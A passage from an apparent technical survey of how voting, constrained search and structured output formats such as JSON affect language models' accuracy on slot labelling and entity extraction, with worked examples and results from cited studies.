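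Zhang and Zhang didn't test a direct prompt, so it is unclear whether the chains helped or hurt. A shorter list of labels did help. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose to 29.7 when a small fine-tuned model supplied the three most likely labels for each pair. CroPrompt had improved slot labelling in the same way.

Explanations can also go into the training data. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5 on explanations from GPT-3 and reported better results than any earlier system. Zhang and Zhang tried something similar with explanations from GPT-5 mini, and T5's F1 on the abstracts fell from 74.1 to 53.5. Qwen2.5 7B gained 1.5 points on the abstracts but lost 2.1 on full papers.

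T5 still found slightly more of the right answers after this training, 78 percent compared with 75. But its precision fell from 75 percent to 44, which suggests that it had become much more likely to predict a relation where the annotators had marked none.

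## Voting when the answer is a set of labels

An ordinary vote counts two sets of slots as separate answers even if they differ in only one slot. Researchers have therefore tried voting on the parts of an output instead of the whole.

### Whole outputs and single slots

Suppose a request has five slots and a model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that a complete output is right is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In five samples, there is a 14 percent chance that no output is fully right, so a vote over whole outputs can't succeed. Even if all the wrong outputs are different, so that two correct ones are enough to win, the vote returns the right set only about 59 percent of the time.

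Voting on each slot separately does better. The majority is right about a slot when at least three of the five samples are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 0.942$$

The probability that all five slots are right is then 0.942⁵, or about 74 percent. The advantage of voting on each slot grows with the size of the output. With ten slots, voting on each slot succeeds 55 percent of the time, compared with at most 16 percent for voting over whole outputs.

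Real gains are smaller because samples share errors. Suppose half of the model's errors come from conventions it hasn't learned, and every sample gets those slots wrong. A single sample still labels 80 percent of slots correctly, but the majority vote is right on only 89 percent of slots and gets all five slots right only 56 percent of the time. Voting would not improve accuracy at all if every error were of this kind.

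*Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such an error. ChatGPT extracted praise for the laptop's speed from the review "Runs real quick", but the annotators had marked the word "Runs". A model biased towards "speed" will probably output it in most samples, so voting would keep the error.

### Spans first, then labels

In their study of named entities, Xie and colleagues voted in two stages. They kept every span that appeared in more than half of the samples, whatever its label, and then gave each remaining span its most common label. If *Yᵢ* is the set of labelled spans in sample *i*, *Sᵢ* the same spans without their labels, and *m* the number of samples, the rule is

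$$\text{keep } s \text{ if } \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(s\in S_i)>\frac{m}{2},\qquad \hat{\ell}(s)=\arg\max_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big((s,\ell)\in Y_i\big)$$

Here are five invented samples for the Luigi's request:

| Sample | four | Luigi's | tomorrow at seven | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | party_size | restaurant_name | one span, time | |
| B | party_size | contact | tomorrow=date, seven=time | |
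| C | party_size | restaurant_name | tomorrow=date, seven=time | table=item |
| D | party_size | missing | tomorrow=date, seven=time | |
| E | party_size | restaurant_name | one span, date | |

All five samples contain a mistake and no two are identical, so a vote over whole outputs would be a five-way tie. In the vote on spans, "four" gets five votes, "Luigi's" gets four, and "tomorrow" and "seven" get three each. The software drops "tomorrow at seven", which gets two votes, and "table", which gets one. In the vote on labels for "Luigi's", restaurant_name gets three votes and contact gets one. The labels for the other spans are unanimous, and the result is the correct set of four slots.

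Voting in stages helps when samples agree on a span but not on its label. If sample E had labelled Luigi's as a location, restaurant_name would have only two votes out of five, and a vote on span–label pairs would drop Luigi's. The two-stage vote would keep the span, which has four votes, and then choose restaurant_name, because the other two labels have one vote each.

The method works in this example only by a narrow margin. If sample B had also contained "tomorrow at seven" as one span, that span would have won by three votes to two. If B had instead left out the date and time, neither reading would have had a majority, and both slots would have been missing from the output. Still, requiring a majority prevents most contradictions. Two spans that each appear in more than half of the samples must appear together in at least one of them, so overlapping spans can't both win unless a sample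 contained both.

### Other voting rules

In one version of CroPrompt, the method that prompts for the intent before the slots, Qin and colleagues take a vote on the intent, then on the spans, then on the label of each span. Their formula keeps a span that gets at least half of the votes.

For product and restaurant reviews, Wang and colleagues count votes for complete pairs such as (graphics, positive). They drew 15 samples and found that a threshold of 7 to 12 votes worked well. They don't say whether they chose the threshold on separate data, so the reported results may slightly overstate performance.

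*EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) votes on the labels before choosing the text spans. The system finds phrases in messages between patients and clinicians and gives each a broad code and a narrower sub-code. A pair of codes might, for instance, mark a phrase as giving information about a diagnostic test. The system keeps each pair that occurs in at least half of the samples. It then picks the span most similar to the other spans sampled for that pair, measuring similarity as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two spans together.

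This rule also gives the right answer for the Luigi's request, and by a wider margin. Four samples contain a date, so the date label gets four votes even though the samples disagree about its boundaries. Three of them mark "tomorrow" and one marks "tomorrow at seven". "Tomorrow" wins because its average similarity to the other candidates is 0.78, compared with 0.33 for "tomorrow at seven".

On the clinical messages, however, the voting rule lowered span F1 from 82.9 to 70.0 with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and F1 for codes and span together from 60.6 to 53.6. F1 for the pairs of codes barely changed (75.5 for a single output and 74.8 with the vote). Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drops to less exact spans in the sampled outputs. The rule itself may also contribute, since it returns one span per pair of codes, and a long message can contain several phrases with the same codes.

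They also tried keeping the spans from the ordinary output at temperature zero and taking only the labels from the vote. This brought the combined score back to 60.4, so the extra samples no longer lowered the score, but they didn't improve it either.

### What the threshold does

Requiring more votes usually raises precision and lowers recall. The table applies different thresholds to the spans in the five Luigi's samples, with labels chosen as before.

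| Votes required | Spans kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A low threshold suits an assistant that asks the user to confirm each slot, because the user can reject a wrong value. A higher one makes more sense if the assistant acts without asking.

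Even a simple majority can be too strict. In *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models had to arrange a list of concepts into a hierarchy, for example with "dog" under "animal". The researchers sampled ten chains of thought and kept each link that most of them contained. For GPT-4o, precision rose from 75.8 percent with one chain to 84.1 percent with the vote, but recall fell from 66.6 to 54.5 percent and F1 from 69.7 to 64.0.

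Recall falls when the samples split their votes. Suppose four of the ten samples put "poodle" under "dog", three under "pet" and three under "animal". No link has a majority, so the final hierarchy leaves "poodle" out, although every sample included it. The same can happen to a slot whose boundaries vary from sample to sample.

### Voting over direct answers

Researchers can also vote over direct answers. The vote would rarely change a single short label, but when the answer is a list, each sample can miss a different item, and the vote can recover the missing items from the other samples.

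The clearest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who used reviews to test voting over both kinds of output. Each prompt had three exemplars. The table gives F1 for a single answer and for a vote over 15 answers.

| What the model writes | Restaurant reviews | Laptop reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 69.70 → 73.22 | 52.90 → 55.01 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 67.24 → 70.39 | 46.28 → 49.77 |

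Voting added 2 to 3.5 points in every case, whether or not the model wrote a chain. Chains lowered the score both before and after voting. On laptop reviews, 15 chains with a vote did worse than a single direct answer. Comparing only one chain with 15 would have made the chains look useful, although the gain came from voting.

A few samples produced most of the gain. On restaurant reviews, a vote over five direct answers already scored 72.5. Even the best result was below the 77.8 scored by BERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task.

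On user requests, the effect of voting depended on the prompt. Qin and colleagues' slot F1 scores on SNIPS, without and with voting, were:

| Model | Direct prompting | CroPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 7B | 26.22 → 31.89 | 28.19 → 34.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.03 → 56.45 | 66.52 → 67.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.02 → 69.01 | 71.79 → 75.32 |
| GPT-4 | 80.39 → 79.95 | 84.66 → 86.56 |

Voting raised every CroPrompt score but clearly helped direct prompting only with AgentLM, the weakest model. Qin and colleagues describe the three-part vote only for CroPrompt, so the two columns may use different voting rules. Neither prompt asks for a chain of thought, so the gains in this table are not evidence about reasoning.

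Qin and colleagues introduced voting because a wrong intent in the first prompt can lead to wrong slots in the second. But voting raised intent accuracy only for AgentLM. Intent accuracy stayed the same for Llama and GPT-3.5 and fell from 98.84 to 98.70 percent for GPT-4. For these three models, the improvement must have come mainly from voting on the slots.

They also tried voting over different prompts. GPT-3.5 answered a direct prompt, CroPrompt, and a version of CroPrompt that asks for the slots first. The vote over these answers reached a slot F1 of 75.20, almost the same as voting over samples of CroPrompt at different temperatures. But voting over prompts got 45.86 percent of whole requests right, compared with 43.56 percent for voting over samples, and its intent accuracy was a point higher. In the original self-consistency experiments on math, varying the prompt had worked much less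 well than sampling different chains. Sampling probably produces less variety when there is no chain, so varying the prompt may be a better way to get it.

### Voting over chains and grammatical analyses

In Nguyen and colleagues' study of slot labelling, voting over plain chains of thought raised slot F1 slightly. On MASSIVE, F1 rose from 36.32 to 37.06 without exemplars and from 44.89 to 47.02 with them. On MTOP, it rose from 22.40 to 22.71 without exemplars and from 28.46 to 29.53 with them. The standard deviations are between 1.6 and 4.6 points, so no single gain is convincing, though all four are in the same direction. With exemplars on MASSIVE, voting over plain chains scored about the same as the specially designed five-step prompt (47.06).

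Nguyen and colleagues didn't vote over direct answers, so their results can't show whether voting over chains is better than voting over the same number of direct answers.

Xie and colleagues' results on named entities varied much more. Their prompt asks one question per label, so the software can take a vote over the answers to each question and add the winning answer to the conversation before asking the next one, or it can run the whole conversation five times and take a vote at the end. The table gives F1 for one answer at temperature 0 and for a vote over five samples at temperature 0.7. The OntoNotes 4 and ACE05 scores are averages over three random sets of 300 sentences.

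| Prompt and vote | OntoNotes 4 | ACE05 | PowerPlantFlat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 35.16 → 35.79 | 29.45 → 29.37 | 27.85 → 28.85 |
| One question per label, vote after each | 38.79 → 39.57 | 35.57 → 31.98 | 36.57 → 33.46 |
| One question per label, vote at the end | 38.79 → 39.15 | 35.57 → 34.38 | 36.57 → 26.98 |

Voting changed little with the plain prompt, but with one question per label it lowered the score on ACE05 and PowerPlantFlat, in one case by almost 10 points. The higher temperature may be part of the reason, since each sample can be worse than the single answer it replaces. Early differences between samples also have more chances to affect later answers when a conversation has many questions.

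Voting helped most with a prompt that did badly without it. When an instruction to analyse the sentence's grammar came at the end of the prompt, single answers on ACE05 scored between 22 and 30, depending on the kind of analysis. Voting raised all of these scores to between 34 and 35, still slightly below the 35.57 of a single answer without analysis. The analysis had apparently caused errors that varied between samples, and the vote removed them.

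In Xie and colleagues' experiments, voting lowered all four scores on ACE05 by 1 to 2.5 points when the instruction to analyse grammar came at the start of the prompt. This doesn't quite fit their claim that voting always helps once grammatical analysis is involved.

### Searching for the best valid output

Voting treats the parts of an output separately, although they constrain one another. Mehta and colleagues had the model score possible answers for each part and then searched for the best combination that obeyed the rules of the task. If *X* is the sentence, *qᵢ* the question about part *i* and *yᵢ* a possible answer, the search looks for

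$$Y^{*}=\arg\max_{Y}\prod_i P(y_i\mid X,q_i)\quad\text{such that } Y \text{ obeys the constraints}$$

Suppose the model's best answer for the date is "tomorrow", with a probability of 0.7, and its best answer for the time is "tomorrow at seven", with 0.5. This pair scores 0.35 but is invalid because the answers overlap. If the second choice for the time is "seven", with 0.4, the pair "tomorrow" and "seven" scores 0.28 and is valid. The search picks this pair, using the date answer to correct the time answer.

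Mehta and colleagues applied this to finding who did what to whom. For each question, the model supplied several candidate phrases. The software treated each phrase as a path from its first word to its last, with a larger penalty the further its score was below the top candidate's. It then looked for the route through the sentence with the lowest total penalty among those that used exactly one phrase per role. The route only moves forward, so the phrases can't overlap.

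For one sentence about Keats's medical training, the model answered "financial security" both when asked what would assure something and when asked what would be assured. The search corrected the first answer to "lifelong career in medicine".

The gain on the smaller dataset was modest, and accuracy on single answers fell. The gain was clearer on the larger dataset, QA-SRL 2.0, where the share of verbs for which T5 got every role right rose from 46.4 to 52.3 percent. Accuracy on single questions barely changed, from 68.6 to 68.9 percent. Before the search, 39 percent of the checks for overlapping answers had found a violation.

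The researchers also tested the method on deciding which phrases refer to the same thing. A model answers yes or no for each pair of phrases, and its answers can contradict one another. If "Al" and "him" refer to the same person, and "him" and "the owner" do too, then "Al" and "the owner" must also match. On a set of news texts, answers from Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, broke this rule in 81 percent of the cases where it applied. Choosing the best consistent set of answers raised F1 from 61.6 to 66.1.

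A search can also use votes as scores. Chen and colleagues did this with their hierarchies, where each concept except the top one must have exactly one parent and there can be no loops. If *P(a)* is the share of samples that contain part *a*, and *xₐ* is 1 if the final output includes it and 0 otherwise, the software maximises

$$\sum_a \big[x_a\log P(a)+(1-x_a)\log(1-P(a))\big]$$

subject to those rules. Without any rules, the sum is highest when the output includes every part with more than half of the votes, so the method reduces to an ordinary majority vote. The rules make the difference for "poodle", which must have a parent. The software therefore chooses "dog", with four votes out of ten, over the alternatives with three.

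For GPT-4o, this raised F1 from 64.0 with the majority vote to 75.9, compared with 69.7 for a single chain. It kept much of the vote's precision, at 80.0 percent, and raised recall to 73.5 percent. The share of hierarchies that satisfied all the rules was 83 percent with a single chain, 75 percent with the majority vote and 99 percent with the search.

On another task, where models turned questions about a scene into small programs, a simpler method did almost as well as the search. It discarded programs that failed to run and voted over the answers of the rest. GPT-4o's answers were right 81.3 percent of the time with the search and 80.3 percent with the simpler method. For flowcharts, the search improved F1 by less than a point on average.

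The gains from more samples levelled off after five to eight, and for Llama 3.1 8B the scores on hierarchies and programs fell slightly with more. Chen and colleagues suspect that small models repeat the same mistakes, which then dominate the vote.

These methods would need some changes for slot labelling. In Mehta and colleagues' questions about verbs, every question has an answer, so the search has to fill every role. Most of an assistant's slots are absent from any given request, so a search would need a score for leaving a slot empty. A rule such as "no overlapping spans" also can't determine which conventions a dataset follows.

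### Using agreement to choose exemplars

Votes can also help a model write its own exemplars. In *Self-Improving for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition with Large Language Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) started with 500 unlabelled sentences. GPT-3.5 labelled each sentence five times, and each entity's agreement score was the number of samples that contained it with the same type. Scores were mostly high for correct entities and low for wrong ones.

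The best version of the method used the two-stage vote to clean up the labels. For each new sentence, it found the 50 most similar sentences in the collection and put the 16 of those with the highest average agreement into the prompt. The table gives F1 scores.

| Exemplars | CoNLL | ACE05 | WikiGold | GENIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.97 | 27.29 | 70.80 | 47.41 | 53.62 |
| Self-labelled, one sample, no vote | 72.07 | 32.20 | 71.81 | 49.54 | 56.40 |
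| Self-labelled, with vote and agreement | 74.51 | 32.27 | 73.98 | 52.06 | 58.20 |
| Labelled by the annotators | 84.30 | 52.72 | 78.20 | 54.78 | 67.50 |

Adding self-labelled exemplars without voting accounted for more than half of the average gain, and voting added another 1.8 points. The method takes less compute to run than an ordinary vote because the repeated sampling happens once, in advance, and each new sentence then needs only one answer.

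On ACE05, the annotators' labels led to scores 20 points higher than the model's own labels did. One likely reason is that a model can't learn a dataset's conventions from its own guesses. Self-labelling 5,000 sentences instead of 500 didn't reliably help, nor did repeating the process for up to eight rounds.

Xie and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate its confidence in each entity from 0 to 5. On CoNLL, the best result with these ratings was 71.4, compared with 75.0 for agreement scores used in the same way. Almost all the ratings were high, so they did little to distinguish correct entities from incorrect ones.

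The method also needs a model that is already fairly good. With Llama 2 13B, self-labelled exemplars lowered F1 on CoNLL from 42.2 to 23.6, and on WikiGold from 28.6 to 8.9, even after a two-stage vote.

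## Reasoning and required output formats such as JSON

A booking program usually requires slots in JSON with fixed field names so that it can read them. It can't use a chain of thought, which is ordinary prose. A developer who wants both the reasoning and the JSON has to decide where to put the reasoning and how strictly to enforce the format, and either decision can change the labels.

### Blocking tokens that break the format

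Constrained decoding guarantees a format by limiting which tokens the model can write. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each can hold. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer modes that convert a schema into rules about which tokens can come next. At every step, the software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

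$$P_C(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}(y_t\text{ is allowed})}{Z_t}$$

Here *Zₜ* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The table shows three invented steps for the Luigi's request, treating each word or field name as one token.

| What comes next | Model's probabilities | Allowed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the output | "Sure" 0.6, "{" 0.4 | "{" | "{" 1.0 |
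| A field name | location 0.5, restaurant_name 0.4, time 0.1 | the four slot names | restaurant_name 0.8, time 0.2 |
| First word of the time | "tomorrow" 0.6, "seven" 0.4 | any text | unchanged |

The rules remove the chatty opening and the nonexistent slot, but they don't help with the third step, because "tomorrow at seven" and "seven" are both valid text.

The software also doesn't look ahead. Suppose today is Thursday and the schema allows only weekday names in lower case. If the model writes letter by letter and starts on "tomorrow", the software allows the "t", because "tuesday" and "thursday" begin with it, and then blocks the "o". The model has to finish one of those two words, though the right answer is "friday". The booking program would accept the wrong day without an error because it fits the schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, warns about this kind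 of result.

### Labels before reasons

A schema can also remove the benefit of a chain of thought without removing the chain. Suppose the output for the Luigi's request looks like this:

```json
{
  "slots": {
    "party_size": "four",
    "restaurant_name": "Luigi's",
    "date": "tomorrow",
    "time": "seven"
  },
  "reasoning": "'Tomorrow' names a day and 'seven' an hour, so they are separate."
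}
```

If the reasoning field comes after the slots in the JSON output, the model has already chosen every slot when it starts the reasoning, as in the variant where LaMDA gave its answer before its chain of thought. Putting the reasoning field first lets the model use the reasoning steps to predict the slots.

Instructions about style can have a similar effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that had the model work through the situation first, it chose driving in all 20 trials. When the same steps were inside a long prompt that also encouraged leading with specifics, it chose driving in 0 or 6 of 20 trials, depending on the version. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt differed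 in other ways too, so answering before reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

There are four main ways to arrange reasoning and labels:

| Arrangement | What the model writes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | JSON with the slots | No steps for converting values |
| Reasoning field | JSON with the reasoning first, then the slots | The model has to reason inside a JSON string |
| Free reasoning, then JSON | Prose, then JSON with the slots | Software has to find where the JSON starts |
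| Second call | Prose, which a second prompt turns into JSON | Extra cost, and possible copying errors |

*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) uses the second arrangement for function calls, in which a model outputs the name and arguments of a function for a program to run. It adds a "think" argument that the model fills in before the others and the program ignores.

### Losses on reasoning, gains on classification

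Tam, Wu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They tested five models with nine prompt wordings per task and used a language model to find the final answer in each output, so that small formatting slips wouldn't count as errors. The table gives accuracy for three models when the prompt asked for ordinary text, when it asked for JSON, and when the software also enforced valid JSON ("JSON mode"). DDXPlus asks for one of 49 diagnoses, and MultiFin for one of five financial topics.

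| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.6 → 49.3 → 29.9 | 89.3 → 89.2 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 48.9 → 65.4 |
| Last letters | 56.7 → 25.2 → 1.8 | 65.4 → 77.0 → 0.7 | 70.1 → 28.0 → 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | 44.1 → 55.5 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 60.3 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 23.4 → 22.6 |
| MultiFin | 63.0 → 64.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 65.2 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 57.7 → 54.8 |

At least for GPT-3.5, the collapse on last letters happened because every response in JSON mode put the answer before the reason. The result therefore mostly measures the loss of the chain of thought, rather than the effect of JSON itself. GPT-4o mini did much better in a newer mode that enforces a full schema. It scored 86.1 percent on last letters, compared with 83.1 in ordinary text, and 91.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 94.6.

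Choosing a diagnosis is closer to choosing an intent or a slot name, and JSON helped all three models on this task. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces errors by limiting the possible answers. But most of the models also improved when the prompt asked for JSON without the software restricting the output, so that can't be the whole explanation. On MultiFin, the differences were small, and only some favoured JSON.

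For most models, answering in free text and then converting the answer to JSON in a second call was nearly as accurate as answering in free text alone. Llama 3 8B was slightly less accurate with the second call because it made mistakes in the conversion.

### The request and the enforcement

JSON mode combines a request for JSON with software that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models, using competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

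With thinking off, the open models averaged 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56 to 92 percent but did not improve the answers. Existing decoding methods correct for the lack of lookahead in the weekday example, but by these figures they could recover only about 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost.

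The format may cause the loss partly by shortening the reasoning. Of about 110,000 structured outputs, 71 percent were shorter than the same model's free-text answer to the same question. Answers that were right in free text were most often wrong in the structured output when the two differed most in length, whichever was longer.

Letting models reason before they formatted their answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using a second call to format the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Thinking before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Some models were more accurate with the second call than in free text, by 7 points for Qwen3-8B on the science questions, so the second call must do more than reformat the answer. Its prompt includes the question again, which may give the model a chance to correct its answer.

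Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell why, though developers may have trained these models on structured output. But when the software enforced XML on math problems, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

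*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the accuracy loss to enforcing JSON than to asking for it, the opposite of what *The Format Tax* reports. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The average from *The Format Tax* is therefore a poor guide to any one model.

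### Hard problems and long schemas

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format hurts when the problem is already near the limit of what the model can do. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, GPT-4o mini did much worse under some ways of requesting structure than others:

| What GPT-4o mini had to produce | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Free-form chain of thought | 60 |
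| Valid JSON, enforced by JSON mode | 51 |
| A long JSON structure, requested in the prompt | 34 |
| A function call, with no other output | 10 |

With only 100 problems, the 9-point loss in JSON mode could be due to chance, but the other two losses are too large for that. In the function-call condition, the model wrote only the call's arguments and had no place to work out the answer.

The long JSON structure asked for the known values, the approach, verified steps and more, so these detailed instructions, and not only the format, could have lowered the scores. To check this, Fan asked for the same content in prose. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o mini scored 62.3 percent with a short prompt, 53.7 with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3 with JSON. About 9 points of the drop from the short prompt to JSON came from the detailed instructions and 19 from the format.

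A short schema did little harm. With a single reasoning field before the answer, GPT-4o mini scored 58.3 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for free-form output in that set of runs. GPT-4o scored 58.7 percent with this field and 17.0 percent with only an answer field, so its score depended heavily on having a place to reason.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without the long structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, mainly because the software cut off about half of its responses at 2,048 tokens. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0 percent. GPT-4o mini's score also fell, but its responses weren't cut off, and a higher limit barely helped. Having it reason first and then write the JSON recovered most of the loss.

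### Enforcement with everything else unchanged

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that enforcement by itself does no harm under certain conditions. (This isn't the Nguyen whose team tested the five-step prompt for slot labelling.) Suppose the model has finished its reasoning *R* and is about to write the answer. If the right answer *Y*\* is allowed by the schema, its probability under constrained decoding is

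$$P_C(Y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{P(Y^*\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*\mid x,R)$$

because no *Zₜ* is greater than 1. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.4 and the software blocks tokens with a total probability of 0.2, the answer's probability rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't apply when a schema forces the model to reason inside JSON or skip reasoning altogether. In the proof, an answer is also correct only if it is in the required format.

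The experiments used open models and kept the prompt and required format fixed. The table gives accuracy on the last-letters task with four-word names when the prompt requested the format, when the software enforced it, and when the software also required exactly four letters.

| Arrangement | Model | Requested | Enforced | Four letters required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then JSON | Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
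| Free reasoning, then JSON | Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning field | Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning field | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

Enforcing JSON made no difference when models had first reasoned freely. It added 64 points for Qwen3.5-9B when the JSON included a reasoning field, but that gain reflects the scoring more than the model's ability. The researchers rejected any output that didn't match the schema exactly, including correct JSON inside the code-block marks that models often add, which ordinary software could remove.

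The four-letter rule can correct the content of an answer. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya" as its answer. The rule led it to write "oyaa" instead. A similar rule for slot labelling could require every value to be a phrase from the request, which would rule out invented phrases but not phrases that start or end in the wrong place.

Llama 3 8B's results show that enforcing the output format can't make up for putting the reasoning in the wrong place. The model got 71.0 percent right when it reasoned in prose before the JSON, but 2.0 percent when it reasoned inside the JSON.

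### What each comparison held fixed

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they changed different things:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, text and JSON mode | Model and question | Request, enforcement and sometimes the order of reason and answer |
| Lee and colleagues, requested and enforced format | Also the prompt | Enforcement |
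| Fan, detailed prose and JSON | Model, question and requested content | Format |
| Nguyen and colleagues, requested and enforced format | Also the prompt and required format | Enforcement |

Performance falls most when the model has no room to reason before answering, and long structures also hurt weaker models on hard problems. Enforcing the format usually matters less, and its measured effect depends on how badly formatted outputs are scored. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answers from such outputs, so enforcement had few formatting errors left to fix and lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong, so enforcement helped. A booking program that rejects anything but valid JSON is closer to Nguyen and colleagues' scoring.

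### Direct tests on extraction

A model can give the answer to a math problem in prose or in JSON, so prose can serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of the format. Slot labelling has no such free-text baseline, because the answer is a list of labels and values. Finding an ordinary slot also takes few reasoning steps, so a format that shortens the model's reasoning should do less harm than in math. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller effects on simple extraction, and warn against extending their results to function calls.

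Few studies have tested this directly. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, had nine open models label more than 100 types of entity in case reports. Enforcing a JSON schema changed F1 by between −1.4 and +0.8 points in seven of the models. These scores count a label as correct if the predicted phrase contains the annotated one or is contained in it. The best score without fine-tuning was only 33.7, so the format was evidently not the main difficulty.

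The other two models normally write out their reasoning before answering. One of them, LLM-jp-4-32B, scored 15.0 without schema enforcement and zero when the schema was enforced from the first token. When it reasoned freely and the schema was enforced only on the answer, it scored 17.2, though it also had up to 900 extra tokens. The other model scored 2.5, 1.6 and 4.8 in the same three conditions. This is the closest test of the problem on extraction, but results from two weak models are limited evidence.

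Output length mattered more. A sentence in this dataset has about 30 different entities on average, and the model has to write out each one with its label. At a limit of 900 tokens, the fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters scored 82 to 83, slightly below two BERT models that tag the text directly. With a higher limit, the same language models scored 88 to 91 and beat both BERT models. A long chain of thought could also use up tokens needed for the labels if both share a limit.

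Other extraction studies also find that enforcing a schema improves the validity of the output more than its accuracy. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. In a test of three models, enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. *Lot Machine* (2026), on auction catalogues, found that enforcement gave most models a small gain, while small models running on local computers produced no valid JSON without it. Very large schemas are a separate problem. In *ExtractBench*, the commercial modes never returned a valid result for company filings with 369 fields.

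None of these studies compares all four arrangements on the same extraction task, so it remains unclear which is best for slot labelling.

### Filling the arguments of a function call

A function call resembles a labelled request, with the function in place of the intent and its arguments in place of the slots. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave small models 200 requests, each with two to four possible functions. Each model reasoned freely up to a token limit and then wrote the call in JSON. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, as percentages of all requests except in the last column.

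| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong or invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | Wrong arguments among calls to the right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 19.5 | 31 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 33 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 27.5 | 52 |

A sentence or two of reasoning almost eliminated wrong function choices but didn't make the arguments more accurate. The five-step prompt for slot labelling similarly produced large gains on intents and small ones on slots. The last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison, since the requests where reasoning corrected the function may also have harder arguments.

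Longer reasoning led the model to wrong answers. When asked about the weather, it once named a function for photosynthesis. The instruction allowed up to 256 tokens, but the model always used them all. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped early, fell from 86.0 percent correct with 32 tokens to 66.5 percent with 256, still far above its 29.5 percent without reasoning. Qi didn't test reasoning models, which may perform better with long chains.

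Qi also had the software choose the most probable function name from the list after 32 tokens of reasoning. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, this always gave the right function, but only 63.5 percent of the calls were correct, compared with 82.5 percent without the constraint. All the errors were in the arguments, which Qi attributes to the fixed text that the software inserted before them. A model's predictions depend on all the preceding tokens, including inserted ones, so the wording or tokenization of that text seems a more likely cause than the constraint itself.

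The published results don't distinguish between arguments the model could copy from the request and arguments it had to calculate. Reasoning steps would probably help more with the calculated ones.

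## Models trained to reason before labelling

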